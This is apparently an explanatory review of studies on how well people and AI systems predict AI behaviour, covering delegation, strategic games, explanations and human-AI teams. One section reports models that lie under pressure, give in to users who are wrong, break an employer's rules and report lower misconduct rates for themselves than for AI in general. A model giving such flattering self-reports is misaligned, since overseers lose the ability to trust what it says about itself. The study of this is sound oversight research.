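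Participants in an online experiment can also ask a chatbot what it would choose. He and colleagues used software to record who copied text from the page, and 11% of participants did so at least once. These participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices were about six points more accurate on the 100-point scale, which suggests that some of them consulted an AI system. Excluding them lowers relative prediction accuracy to between 0.05 and 0.17 and hardly changes the slopes. The software couldn't detect anyone who typed the question into a phone, so the remaining figures may still overstate how accurate people's unaided predictions are.

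Outside the laboratory, asking an AI system is a good way to find out what it would do. In an experiment on beliefs, a participant who asks a chatbot spoils the result, because the experimenter learns the chatbot's answer instead of what the participant thought beforehand. The answer might also mislead the participant if she asks one of the Gemini models about GPT-4o.

### How better alignment can do harm

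He and colleagues also modeled how these beliefs affect someone who can delegate. Suppose Dana must decide how much to give to an unfamiliar charity, and the ideal donation depends on how effective the charity is. She can give her usual amount, study the charity to find the ideal amount and give that, or let an AI system decide. Her loss is the square of the difference between the donation and the ideal one.

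Let σ² be the variance of the ideal donation around her usual one, c the cost of studying the charity, and b the amount by which the AI's donation misses the ideal. Then

- giving the usual amount loses σ² on average,
- studying the charity loses c,
- delegating loses b².

But Dana thinks the AI is more like her than it is. She believes it misses by only r × b, where r is between 0 and 1, so she expects to lose r²b². She delegates if this expected loss is less than both σ² and c. Relative prediction accuracy is an estimate of r.

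Suppose σ is $10, r is 0.5, and studying the charity would take so long that Dana never does it. Her old AI system gives $21 too much, while a new one that is better aligned with what she wants gives $19 too much.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How far it misses the ideal donation | $21 | $19 |
| How far Dana thinks it misses | $10.50 | $9.50 |
| Loss she expects from delegating | 110 | 90 |
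| Loss from giving her usual amount | 100 | 100 |
| What she does | Gives her usual amount | Delegates |
| Her actual loss | 100 | 361 |

The new system is better, but Dana is worse off because she now uses it. With accurate beliefs she would have used neither system. Further improvements would help her, and once the system misses by less than $10 she is right to delegate. The harm comes entirely from her decision to start delegating, since a better system can't hurt someone who delegates the same decisions as before. A smaller r widens the range of errors at which she delegates but shouldn't. If r were 0.2, Dana would trust a system that missed by up to $50, and if it were 0.08, she would trust one that missed by up to $125.

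Self-projection leads to a similar mistake. Suppose a system always gives the right amount for the average person, loss is the square of the miss in dollars, and people who give their usual amount themselves lose 100. Dana would like to give $16 more than the average person. If her projection slope is 0.4, she thinks the system will make up 40% of the difference and miss by only $9.60. She expects to lose 92, so she delegates, and actually loses 256. Eli would like to give $17 more than the average person, so he expects a miss of $10.20 and a loss of 104. He gives his usual amount instead and loses only 100, because his tastes are unusual enough to keep him from delegating.

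The argument is valid, but it assumes that users are sure of their mistaken predictions. Someone might predict that an AI will choose as people do only because she has no idea how it differs from them. Her expected loss from delegating then includes the variance of her belief about the AI's choice, and if that variance is large, she will make the decision herself. Participants in the experiment gave a single number per problem, so the results don't show how confident they were. They also never had the chance to delegate.

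### Agents that know something about the user

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, did let people delegate, and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions describing their preferences. For each person, the researchers gave one AI agent her 13 choices and another her instructions. She picked one of the agents to choose for her in 13 new problems, then made her own choices in those problems without knowing they would be used to test the agents.

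An agent that saw a person's past choices matched 74% of her new ones, and an agent that saw her instructions matched 71%, so people who expect agents like these to choose as they would are often right. It is harder to predict which agent will match more of a person's choices. People guessed how many choices each agent would match, earning 25 cents for each correct guess, and greatly overestimated the difference between the two. Most delegated to the agent they thought was better, but the share who picked the one that did better wasn't significantly above 50%.

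However, picking the better agent was a hard test. Three percentage points is less than half a choice out of 13, so luck often decided which agent did better, and the two tied for a quarter of the participants. The exaggerated difference is better evidence of a false belief. That belief could lead someone to spend a long time perfecting her instructions when two examples of her choices would, on average, have worked as well. Ellis and Huang found much the same results with GPT-5.4.

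The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions, because an AI system might have written the text. This precaution was important because AI-written instructions in the same experiment predicted people's choices about as well as the choice data did.

People can also rate an agent that speaks for them more highly than its score on an independent test would suggest. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), one participant felt that an agent had captured their real view, although an independent assessment found that it agreed little with their stated opinion. The paper suggests that finding areas of agreement excited participants, and that they may have remembered these successes better than the failures. But a person can also come to agree with an agent by moving toward its position. In that case, the person's earlier statement is a poor standard for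 judging the agent, and their satisfaction may not be a mistake.

### Beliefs about AI opponents

People also need to predict an AI when it is their opponent in a game rather than working for them. Economists often infer what a player believes about an opponent from the player's move. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used this method with 72 university students in April 2024. In groups of three, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won £3.

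Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so no sensible player should choose a higher number. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44, and so on down to zero. If all players reason this way without limit and expect the others to do the same, they choose zero, but most people stop after a step or two.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the chatbots. Barak and Costa-Gomes conclude that people expect AI opponents to be more rational. Asked to explain their choice, six of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots mentioned the chatbots' ability to reason their way to zero. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize.

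Both chatbots (the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and Claude 2) chose 50. The students' mistake did them no harm. If both opponents choose m and the student chooses a lower number, x, the target is 2(2m + x)/9, which is always closer to x than to m. Every number below 50 therefore won the full prize, whatever the student had expected the chatbots to choose.

This also makes the students' choices hard to interpret. Choosing zero beats two chatbots that choose the same positive number and ties with two that choose zero, so a student who expected only that the chatbots would agree with each other could safely choose zero without thinking them rational. The written explanations are better evidence of what the students believed, but they came from only 11 people, who wrote them after choosing and were not paid for accuracy.

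A paid forecast of the chatbots' choices would have been more informative, but the experiment collected paid forecasts only for human opponents. The students divided 17 tokens among ranges of numbers to predict what the 17 other people in the session would choose, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning £3. The students also always played the chatbots last, so practice could also have affected their choices. Without the session that began with the matching game against humans, the difference in average choices shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

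He and colleagues asked for predictions directly and found the opposite mistake. Their participants expected the AI to choose about 49 in a similar guessing game, almost exactly what people chose, but GPT-4o chose 24. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students, mostly from quantitative subjects, acted as if AI would choose lower numbers than people, but the models they faced chose 50. The students' belief fits other models better. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) repeated 16 classic guessing experiments with AI players, according to a news page from HSE, a Russian university. In that study, most language models chose lower numbers than humans and adapted to how sophisticated their opponents were, but none found the best strategy in the two-player version, where zero can never lose.

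People don't always seem to expect AI to cooperate, either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player, who still received the money. People trusted their partner 62% of the time when ChatGPT decided and 74% when the person did. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. They also rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative in a questionnaire.

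Predictions may not explain all of this difference. The same people said they cared less about equality when AI made the other player's decision, and someone who cares less about equality may cooperate less whatever she expects the other player to do. The coordination game is easier to interpret because both players want to make the same choice. In that game, 60% picked the most popular option when ChatGPT decided for their partner, compared with 69% when the partner decided, probably because they were less sure what ChatGPT would do.

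### What an AI should do

To "expect" something can mean to predict it or to demand it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied the second kind of expectation in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*. They showed 1,153 people in Britain the 11 ways to divide £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Some participants read that a person was dividing the money, and others that a language model was doing so on a person's behalf. Participants rated each division from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and could win 50p if their rating for a randomly chosen division matched the most common rating in their group.

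The economists Krupka and Weber introduced this method, called *norm elicitation*, in 2013. It pays people for knowing what others approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou could therefore score the answers without running a language model, and nothing a model did could have shown an answer to be wrong. The instructions were also a little confusing, because they asked people for their own honest opinions but paid them for giving the most common answer. Someone who disagreed with the majority had to choose between answering honestly and trying to earn the payment.

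People rated an equal split as the most acceptable division, whether a human or an AI made it. But they judged eight of the 11 divisions more harshly when a language model made them than when a human did, including every division that kept more than half of the money. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving away £4 scored about 0.2 lower for AI.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated decisions to reject an offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. They thought it no more appropriate to reject a stingy offer from an AI than from a person. But they found it more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half when the offer came from an AI, perhaps because the AI was being generous with its user's money. They had no clear objection to an AI rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

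These findings show which conduct people would tolerate, but not which conduct they expect. In He and colleagues' 100-token dictator game, people predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32 tokens, and it gave away 49. They would have been almost exactly right if they had predicted the equal split that the British participants approved of most. But predictions based on approval would probably have been inaccurate in the prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time.

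## Predicting a model from what it says about itself

The people who predicted GPT-4o's choices about gambles and gifts had seen none of its answers. Chatbot users usually have more to go on, because the chatbot explains its answers and will describe its own habits if asked. Such explanations help AI systems predict one another, but people who read them became more confident and hardly more accurate. Models' general descriptions of their own behavior fit other models about as well as they fit the model that wrote them.

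### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States how likely it was that a language model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers after reading the model's explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants earned a flat $5 or $8, with no bonus for accuracy.

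The researchers compared these judgments with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

They then defined two gaps between people and the model. The *calibration gap* is the difference in calibration error. They calculated this error by grouping the judgments as in Murphy's decomposition, but averaged the distances between stated probabilities and shares of correct answers without squaring them. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in AUC, here the chance that a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers described the problem as "a disconnect between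 what LLMs know and what people think they know".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
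| People, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

People given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59, much closer to guessing (0.5) than to the AUC for the models' own confidence. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

People were also overconfident, but the choice of questions exaggerates this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who said 85% every time would have been right on average for the larger sample but 22 points too high in this experiment. The low AUC is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because it depends only on how people's ratings ranked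 the answers.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure, regardless of their actual confidence. People gave higher probabilities to answers with longer explanations. (For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.) But the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's stated confidence. Participants earned nothing extra for reading carefully, which may partly explain why length influenced them.

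People also gave lower probabilities when an explanation sounded unsure. The researchers therefore estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the judgments from the second experiment where the two matched, such as "not sure" when GPT-3.5's confidence was 65% or lower and "sure" when it was above 75%. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and people judging GPT-4o mini were better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

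These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. The AUC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20 across all the cutoffs they tried, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. The improvement also doesn't show that people understood the model better, since they could have lowered their estimates simply because they noticed the words "I am not sure".

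Matched wording didn't lead people to choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. People who doubted an answer had no way to find a better one. A supervisor who can look things up can do better, because she can check the answers she doubts.

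### Eagles and penguins

A model's explanation of one answer may also help someone predict its answers to related questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", it is correct, but its explanation has misled the observer about how it would answer.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) introduces *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets people infer a model's answers to related questions. The paper measures it by precision and generality. *Precision* is the share of people's inferences that match the model's actual answers, excluding questions where people couldn't infer an answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. The explanation "all birds can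 fly" is more general than "eagles can fly" because it covers a wider range of questions.

Crowd workers paid a flat rate of about $18 an hour read explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given for their answers to yes-or-no questions. The workers then inferred whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" to related questions, or said that they couldn't guess. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 83% for GPT-4, compared with 91.5% for explanations written by people. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that it wasn't hard to find pork belly there.

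Explanations that readers rated as more accurate and logical were no more precise (the correlation was about 0.01). Different readers' ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings can't account for the result. Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

Workers had to follow the model's stated reasoning even when it was wrong. A worker who suspected that the model knew about penguins still had to infer "yes". Precision therefore measures how consistently a model's answers follow from its explanations, which isn't quite the same as how well people can predict it. The experiment had no group that predicted without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed to the 83%.

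Most of what people ask a chatbot for can't be answered with yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer texts by breaking each explanation into separate points. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of another article should include that article's key event. Depending on the type of explanation, 81% or 89% of the points carried over to new summaries, but only 51% or 59% carried over to new medical advice. Explanations of medical advice were also harder to apply, because they depended on one patient's symptoms.

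### Do people predict better with explanations?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. Twenty-eight unpaid volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 15 correct guesses out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

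The small gain in accuracy may be due to chance, and a second look could have raised people's confidence even without an explanation. Still, the pattern resembles the earlier experiment, where long explanations also made people more confident without improving their judgment.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the next question. People struggled when the next question changed an assumption, for example by replacing the king of France with a president, because the explanation rarely covered the new situation. They were right on 36% of these questions without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than tossing a coin. Sometimes a plausible detail led people away from a correct guess. One volunteer noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred that GPT-4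 would call police work dangerous.

Two AI judges did the same task for three models, including GPT-4, and explanations helped them much more, raising the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, and the weaker one probably did so often without explanations, since it was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of questions. Some of its gain may therefore have come from answering more often rather than predicting better.

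On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers nearly as well as the workers agreed with one another. But those workers were following strict rules of inference, while Hong and Roth's volunteers were free to guess as they liked. AI judges may be good substitutes for people only when those people are applying a rule rather than forming their own impressions.

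None of these three experiments paid their human participants for accuracy, and only Steyvers and colleagues asked for probabilities. Recording only yes-or-no guesses leaves out much of an explanation's effect. Suppose a volunteer thinks there is a 55% chance that the model will answer "yes", and an explanation raises this to 90%. She guesses "yes" both times, so her accuracy can't change. But if the model answers "yes" 90% of the time, her expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.09.

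An explanation can also make people overconfident, which a count of correct guesses doesn't measure. Suppose Hong and Roth's volunteers had been 70% sure of every guess before reading the explanations and 90% sure afterwards. At their actual accuracy, their average Brier score would have worsened from 0.244 to 0.303, even though they guessed right slightly more often. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Nobody can tell whether this happened, because a confidence of 4.38 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

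### How much of the gap explanations close

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, with only AI systems as observers. In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees all of this and a description of another patient, who differs from the first in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. It predicts what the first model will say about the new patient. It also makes the prediction without seeing the explanation.

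Accuracy has less room to rise when the predictor already does well without explanations. The researchers therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. If A₀ is accuracy without explanations and A₁ is accuracy with them, then

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

A normalized gain of 1 means that explanations make prediction perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make prediction worse. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This closed 9.55 points of the 27.5-point gap to perfect accuracy, a normalized gain of 0.35.

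The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped for all 18 models, closing between 11% of the gap for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger models did better within those two families, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

No explanation could close all of the remaining gap, because the models don't always answer the same question the same way. Even a predictor who knew the most likely answer to every question could have reached a gain of only 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. Both models' actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

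Explanations misled all five predictors at once in 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models the researchers list. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

These results show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that people can use it. The same formula gives Hong and Roth's volunteers a gain of 0.020/0.386, or about 5%. The comparison is rough, since the volunteers were predicting an older model on general-knowledge questions. There is also reason to expect people to gain less than the AI predictors did. The AI predictors expected a different answer too often. When the first model's answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a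 change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% with them. Hong and Roth's volunteers often assumed that the answer would stay the same, so they would have had less of this error to correct.

Explanations also helped the better predictors less, raising accuracy by about 5 points for the two strongest and by 11 or 12 for the other three. People who already know a system well might also gain less, while novices might learn more but be more easily swayed by a persuasive story. Testing this would mean giving people the same pairs of patients and asking them for probabilities, preferably paying them for accuracy.

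### Asking a model about its own conduct

An overseer could ask a model how it behaves instead of reading its explanations one at a time. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether the replies are useful, using nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. It compared them on nine tests of behavior, including giving in to a user who is wrong, lying under pressure and breaking an employer's rules.

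Each test covers a range of situations, which in the test of giving in are academic subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one, then asked the model to estimate that rate. The score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, which is 1 if the estimates track the differences between situations perfectly and 0 if they don't at all.

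| Whose answers, and about whom | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers, each about itself | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Models could barely predict their own conduct from a description alone. Giving them the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the researchers asked about AI in general, and the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The last row has an advantage because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their mistakes. In a fairer test, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own conduct and at 0.25 with other models' conduct.

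The correlation of 0.04 is so low partly because models denied that they would misbehave. Llama 3.3, for example, estimated that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, and an estimate that never varies scores zero. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were asked which of two situations was more likely to bring out the behavior. Their comparisons therefore gave some indication of where misconduct was more likely, even when their direct estimates were close to zero.

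Correlation measures only whether the estimates rise and fall with the real rates, so a model could score well and still put every rate too low, as also happened. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI in general. When the models could see the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. An overseer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave will get a better estimate by asking it about AI in general, because the answer tracks the model's conduct at least as well and is less flattering.

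### How both results can hold

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of individual decisions help predict it, while Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's statements about itself are mostly generic. If an explanation attributes a diagnosis of heart disease to the patient's chest pain, the predictor learns what to expect for a similar patient without chest pain. A statement about how often the model gives in to users has to sum up many conversations, none of which are in its context. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation that produces an answer contains whatever determines that answer, but not a rate across many situations. This would explain the difference, but they didn't test it directly.

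The studies also differ in what they compare. Mayne and colleagues' main result compares an explanation with no explanation, while Blandfort and Pawar compare statements about oneself with statements about AI in general. The two studies' results looked much more alike when Mayne and colleagues ran a test closer to Blandfort and Pawar's, replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in all five model families the substitutes kept at least 88% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible reason for the answer, which another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining 2 to 4 points as evidence that models have some special access to their own reasoning, and Blandfort and Pawar's results don't rule out an advantage that small.

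How much a model's explanations help with prediction also depends on the subject. They closed 43% of the gap on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where some of the smaller models' explanations made prediction worse. There is no obvious reason for a model to misdescribe how it diagnoses heart disease, but its training may well discourage it from admitting to misconduct.

The best predictor of a model's conduct that Blandfort and Pawar found was how other models had behaved, which correlated with the model's own conduct at 0.53. This works because models tend to misbehave in the same situations, and it fails where they don't. In one test, models acted as airline agents while customers pressed them to break company rules. Models differed widely in when they gave in, and the correlation with other models' behavior was −0.09. The model's predictions of its own behavior had a correlation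 of only 0.11, even when it was shown the opening of each task. Both figures are very uncertain because the test compared only seven situations, but neither method offers much help in a case where an overseer would most want to know about one particular model.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but did not improve broadly at predicting other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions partly described their behavior before training.

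## Reading beliefs from decisions in human-AI teams

Another way to find out what people believe about an AI system is to watch what they do with its advice. Someone who accepts an answer without checking it presumably thinks it is probably right, and an experimenter who sets the payoffs can work out how confident that person must be. In these experiments, people learn to anticipate the system's errors well when the errors follow a simple, reliable pattern, and much less well when they are partly random. Such experiments are less useful for measuring how accurate a belief is, because people with very different beliefs can make the same decision.

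### The factory game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set out the method with a simple game. Workers from Amazon's online labor market watched objects move along a factory line and judged whether each one was defective. A simulated AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept it or press "Compute", which gave the right answer but earned them nothing. They saw the result after each choice.

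| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

The worker couldn't judge the objects herself, because the researchers had decided at random which kinds were defective. She could learn only Marvin's error boundary. Marvin's errors followed a rule the researchers chose, such as "wrong whenever the object is a small circle".

Suppose she thinks Marvin has a chance p of being right about an object. If she accepts, she earns on average

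4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents,

which is more than zero when p is above 80%. This is the checking rule for supervisors in another form. By pressing Compute she gives up the 4 cents she would have earned from a right answer, and a wrong answer leaves her 20 cents worse off than a right one, so she should check when the chance of an error is above 4/20, or 20%.

Accepting therefore suggests that she puts Marvin's chance of being right at 80% or more, and pressing Compute suggests 80% or less. We learn little from a single decision, but a series shows which objects she distrusts. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker whose Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones, so her mental model was too narrow. After several losses she began overriding it on those too, made one more mistake with a small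 red circle, and from then on overrode Marvin on small circles of either color. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. A mental model can also be too broad. Someone who overrode Marvin on all small shapes would give up 4 cents on every small square.

Earnings are only a rough measure of how good a worker's mental model is, because the two kinds of mistake differ so much in cost. A worker who accepts five wrong answers from the AI earns 80 cents less than the maximum, and so does one who overrides 20 right answers.

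### Simple errors and random errors

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Workers earned more when Marvin's errors followed one simple rule, such as "red and square", than when the errors followed a double rule, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Workers generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which leave more rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules like "red and square", and five allow 40.

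In other versions, the rule had random exceptions.

| Chance of an error when the object fits the rule | Chance of an error when it doesn't | Share of workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | Rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% |

People coped when the AI was sometimes right in cases where the rule called for an error, but not when it also made errors outside those cases. Bansal and colleagues conclude that workers find a boundary with errors on both sides hard to learn.

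However, the payoffs made the last version hard even for someone who knew the rule. Outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting was still the better choice, but it earned an average of only 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. After 100 such objects, the success rate a worker had seen would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, and the true rate was only 5 points above the 80% threshold, so she could hardly be sure that she was gaining anything by accepting. A worker who put Marvin's chance of being right at 78% outside the rule and 15% inside it would have an excellent mental model but would still make the wrong choice on every object outside the rule. The 50% figure therefore doesn't show that workers failed to notice the pattern.

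Judging decisions by their outcomes can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues point to many rounds in the version with a 70% chance of error where Marvin was right but most workers overrode it. If those objects fitted the rule, overriding was sensible, because accepting Marvin's answer would have lost 10 cents on average.

The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also excluded some who tried but failed to learn the rule, so the typical worker may have learned less than the results suggest.

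Still, the main recommendation is sound. A developer should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate system whose errors are easier to learn. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and errs at random, while another is right 90% of the time and errs only on small circles. With Marvin's payoffs, a person does best with the first system by accepting everything, which earns her 3 cents per object. With the second, she can earn 3.6 cents by overriding the small circles, but until she learns that rule, accepting everything earns her only 2 cents.

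An error can follow a strict rule and still look random to the user. A medical system may err whenever a patient has stopped taking their pills. The doctor knows when this has happened and can learn to allow for the error. If the system errs because of a pattern in the laboratory data that the doctor never sees, the doctor will notice only that it sometimes fails.

### Which rules people can find

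The factory game had few features and simple rules, while modern AI systems are far more complicated. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that complexity itself isn't the obstacle. They claim that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the algorithm comes to mind easily in that setting. On social media, people readily think of likes, but not of the number of commas in a post.
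- **Compact:** people can treat the algorithm as one idea. Ranking posts by how recent they are is compact. Ranking them by likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views, is not.
- **Aligned:** a person who applies the idea gets the same result as the algorithm. A program that often misjudges how caring a post is fails this condition, even if people guess that it is looking for caring posts.

To test this, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter, now X. Five met all three conditions, including one that ranked posts by GPT-4o's ratings of their writing quality. Each of the 1,250 American participants studied a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on ten practice pairs, but not on the 30 test pairs that followed.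 They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer above 15, the number they could expect from guessing.

| | Algorithms meeting all three conditions | Algorithms failing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85% | 54% |
| Accuracy for individual algorithms | 79.6% or higher | 61.6% or lower |
| Participants whose description largely or fully matched the algorithm | 61% | Under 1% |

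(The 61% doesn't quite fit the number of people, which was 125. With an average of 50 participants per algorithm, the five algorithms would have had about 250, and the share would be about half.)

Participants had more trouble finding the rule than applying it. Those whose description of the rule was perfect predicted 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. The wrong descriptions usually named the most familiar factors. When the algorithm ignored likes, views and other measures of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it used them.

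People could also succeed with the wrong rule. One participant put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm she was predicting used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In this set of posts, ranking by likes gave the same answers as ranking by replies, so nobody could tell from a person's choices which of the two she was using. About 8% of participants scored 80% or more but described a rule that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. Their predictions would probably fail on posts where their rule and the algorithm disagreed.

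The theory is partly true by definition, since anyone who thinks of the right idea, can keep it in mind and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly. It is more informative that people came close to guessing when an algorithm failed even one condition. This result depends somewhat on the choice of algorithms. In an earlier version of the experiment, people did better than expected on a ratio of likes to views, which isn't compact. Popowski and colleagues found that simpler rules gave many of the same answers, and they later revised the set of algorithms. They made some algorithms unaligned by swapping posts at random, so even someone who knew the rule would have made mistakes. The test pairs were easy, because one post always came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth.

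Marvin's simplest error rules meet all three conditions, while random errors remove the alignment. But Popowski and colleagues warn that predicting errors is a different task from predicting behavior in general. A system can therefore be very predictable and still hard to oversee. Suppose a program labels photographs as dogs or cats and is right 98% of the time. Someone who has never seen it work can predict 98% of its labels by looking at the photographs, but she won't foresee any of its errors.

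### Does understanding the system help people catch its errors?

In aviation and other dangerous work, operators who understand how a machine works tend to be better at noticing when it goes wrong. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether the same is true of an AI writing assistant. They asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter using an assistant that ran on a version of GPT-3.5. Whenever a participant asked for help, the assistant offered up to five continuations, and the researchers made two in every five contain a grammar or spelling mistake.

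Beforehand, half the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. The researchers expected the second group to accept fewer flawed suggestions.

| | Short video | Long video |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven questions about the assistant | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
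| Native English speakers | 67% | 42% |

The people who understood the assistant better caught no more errors than the other group, and possibly fewer. Of the suggestions they chose, 22.6% contained errors, compared with 14.6% for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). Their finished letters also contained more mistakes, and that difference was statistically significant. Both groups noticed many of the errors, since 40% of the suggestions they chose would have contained errors if they had chosen at random.

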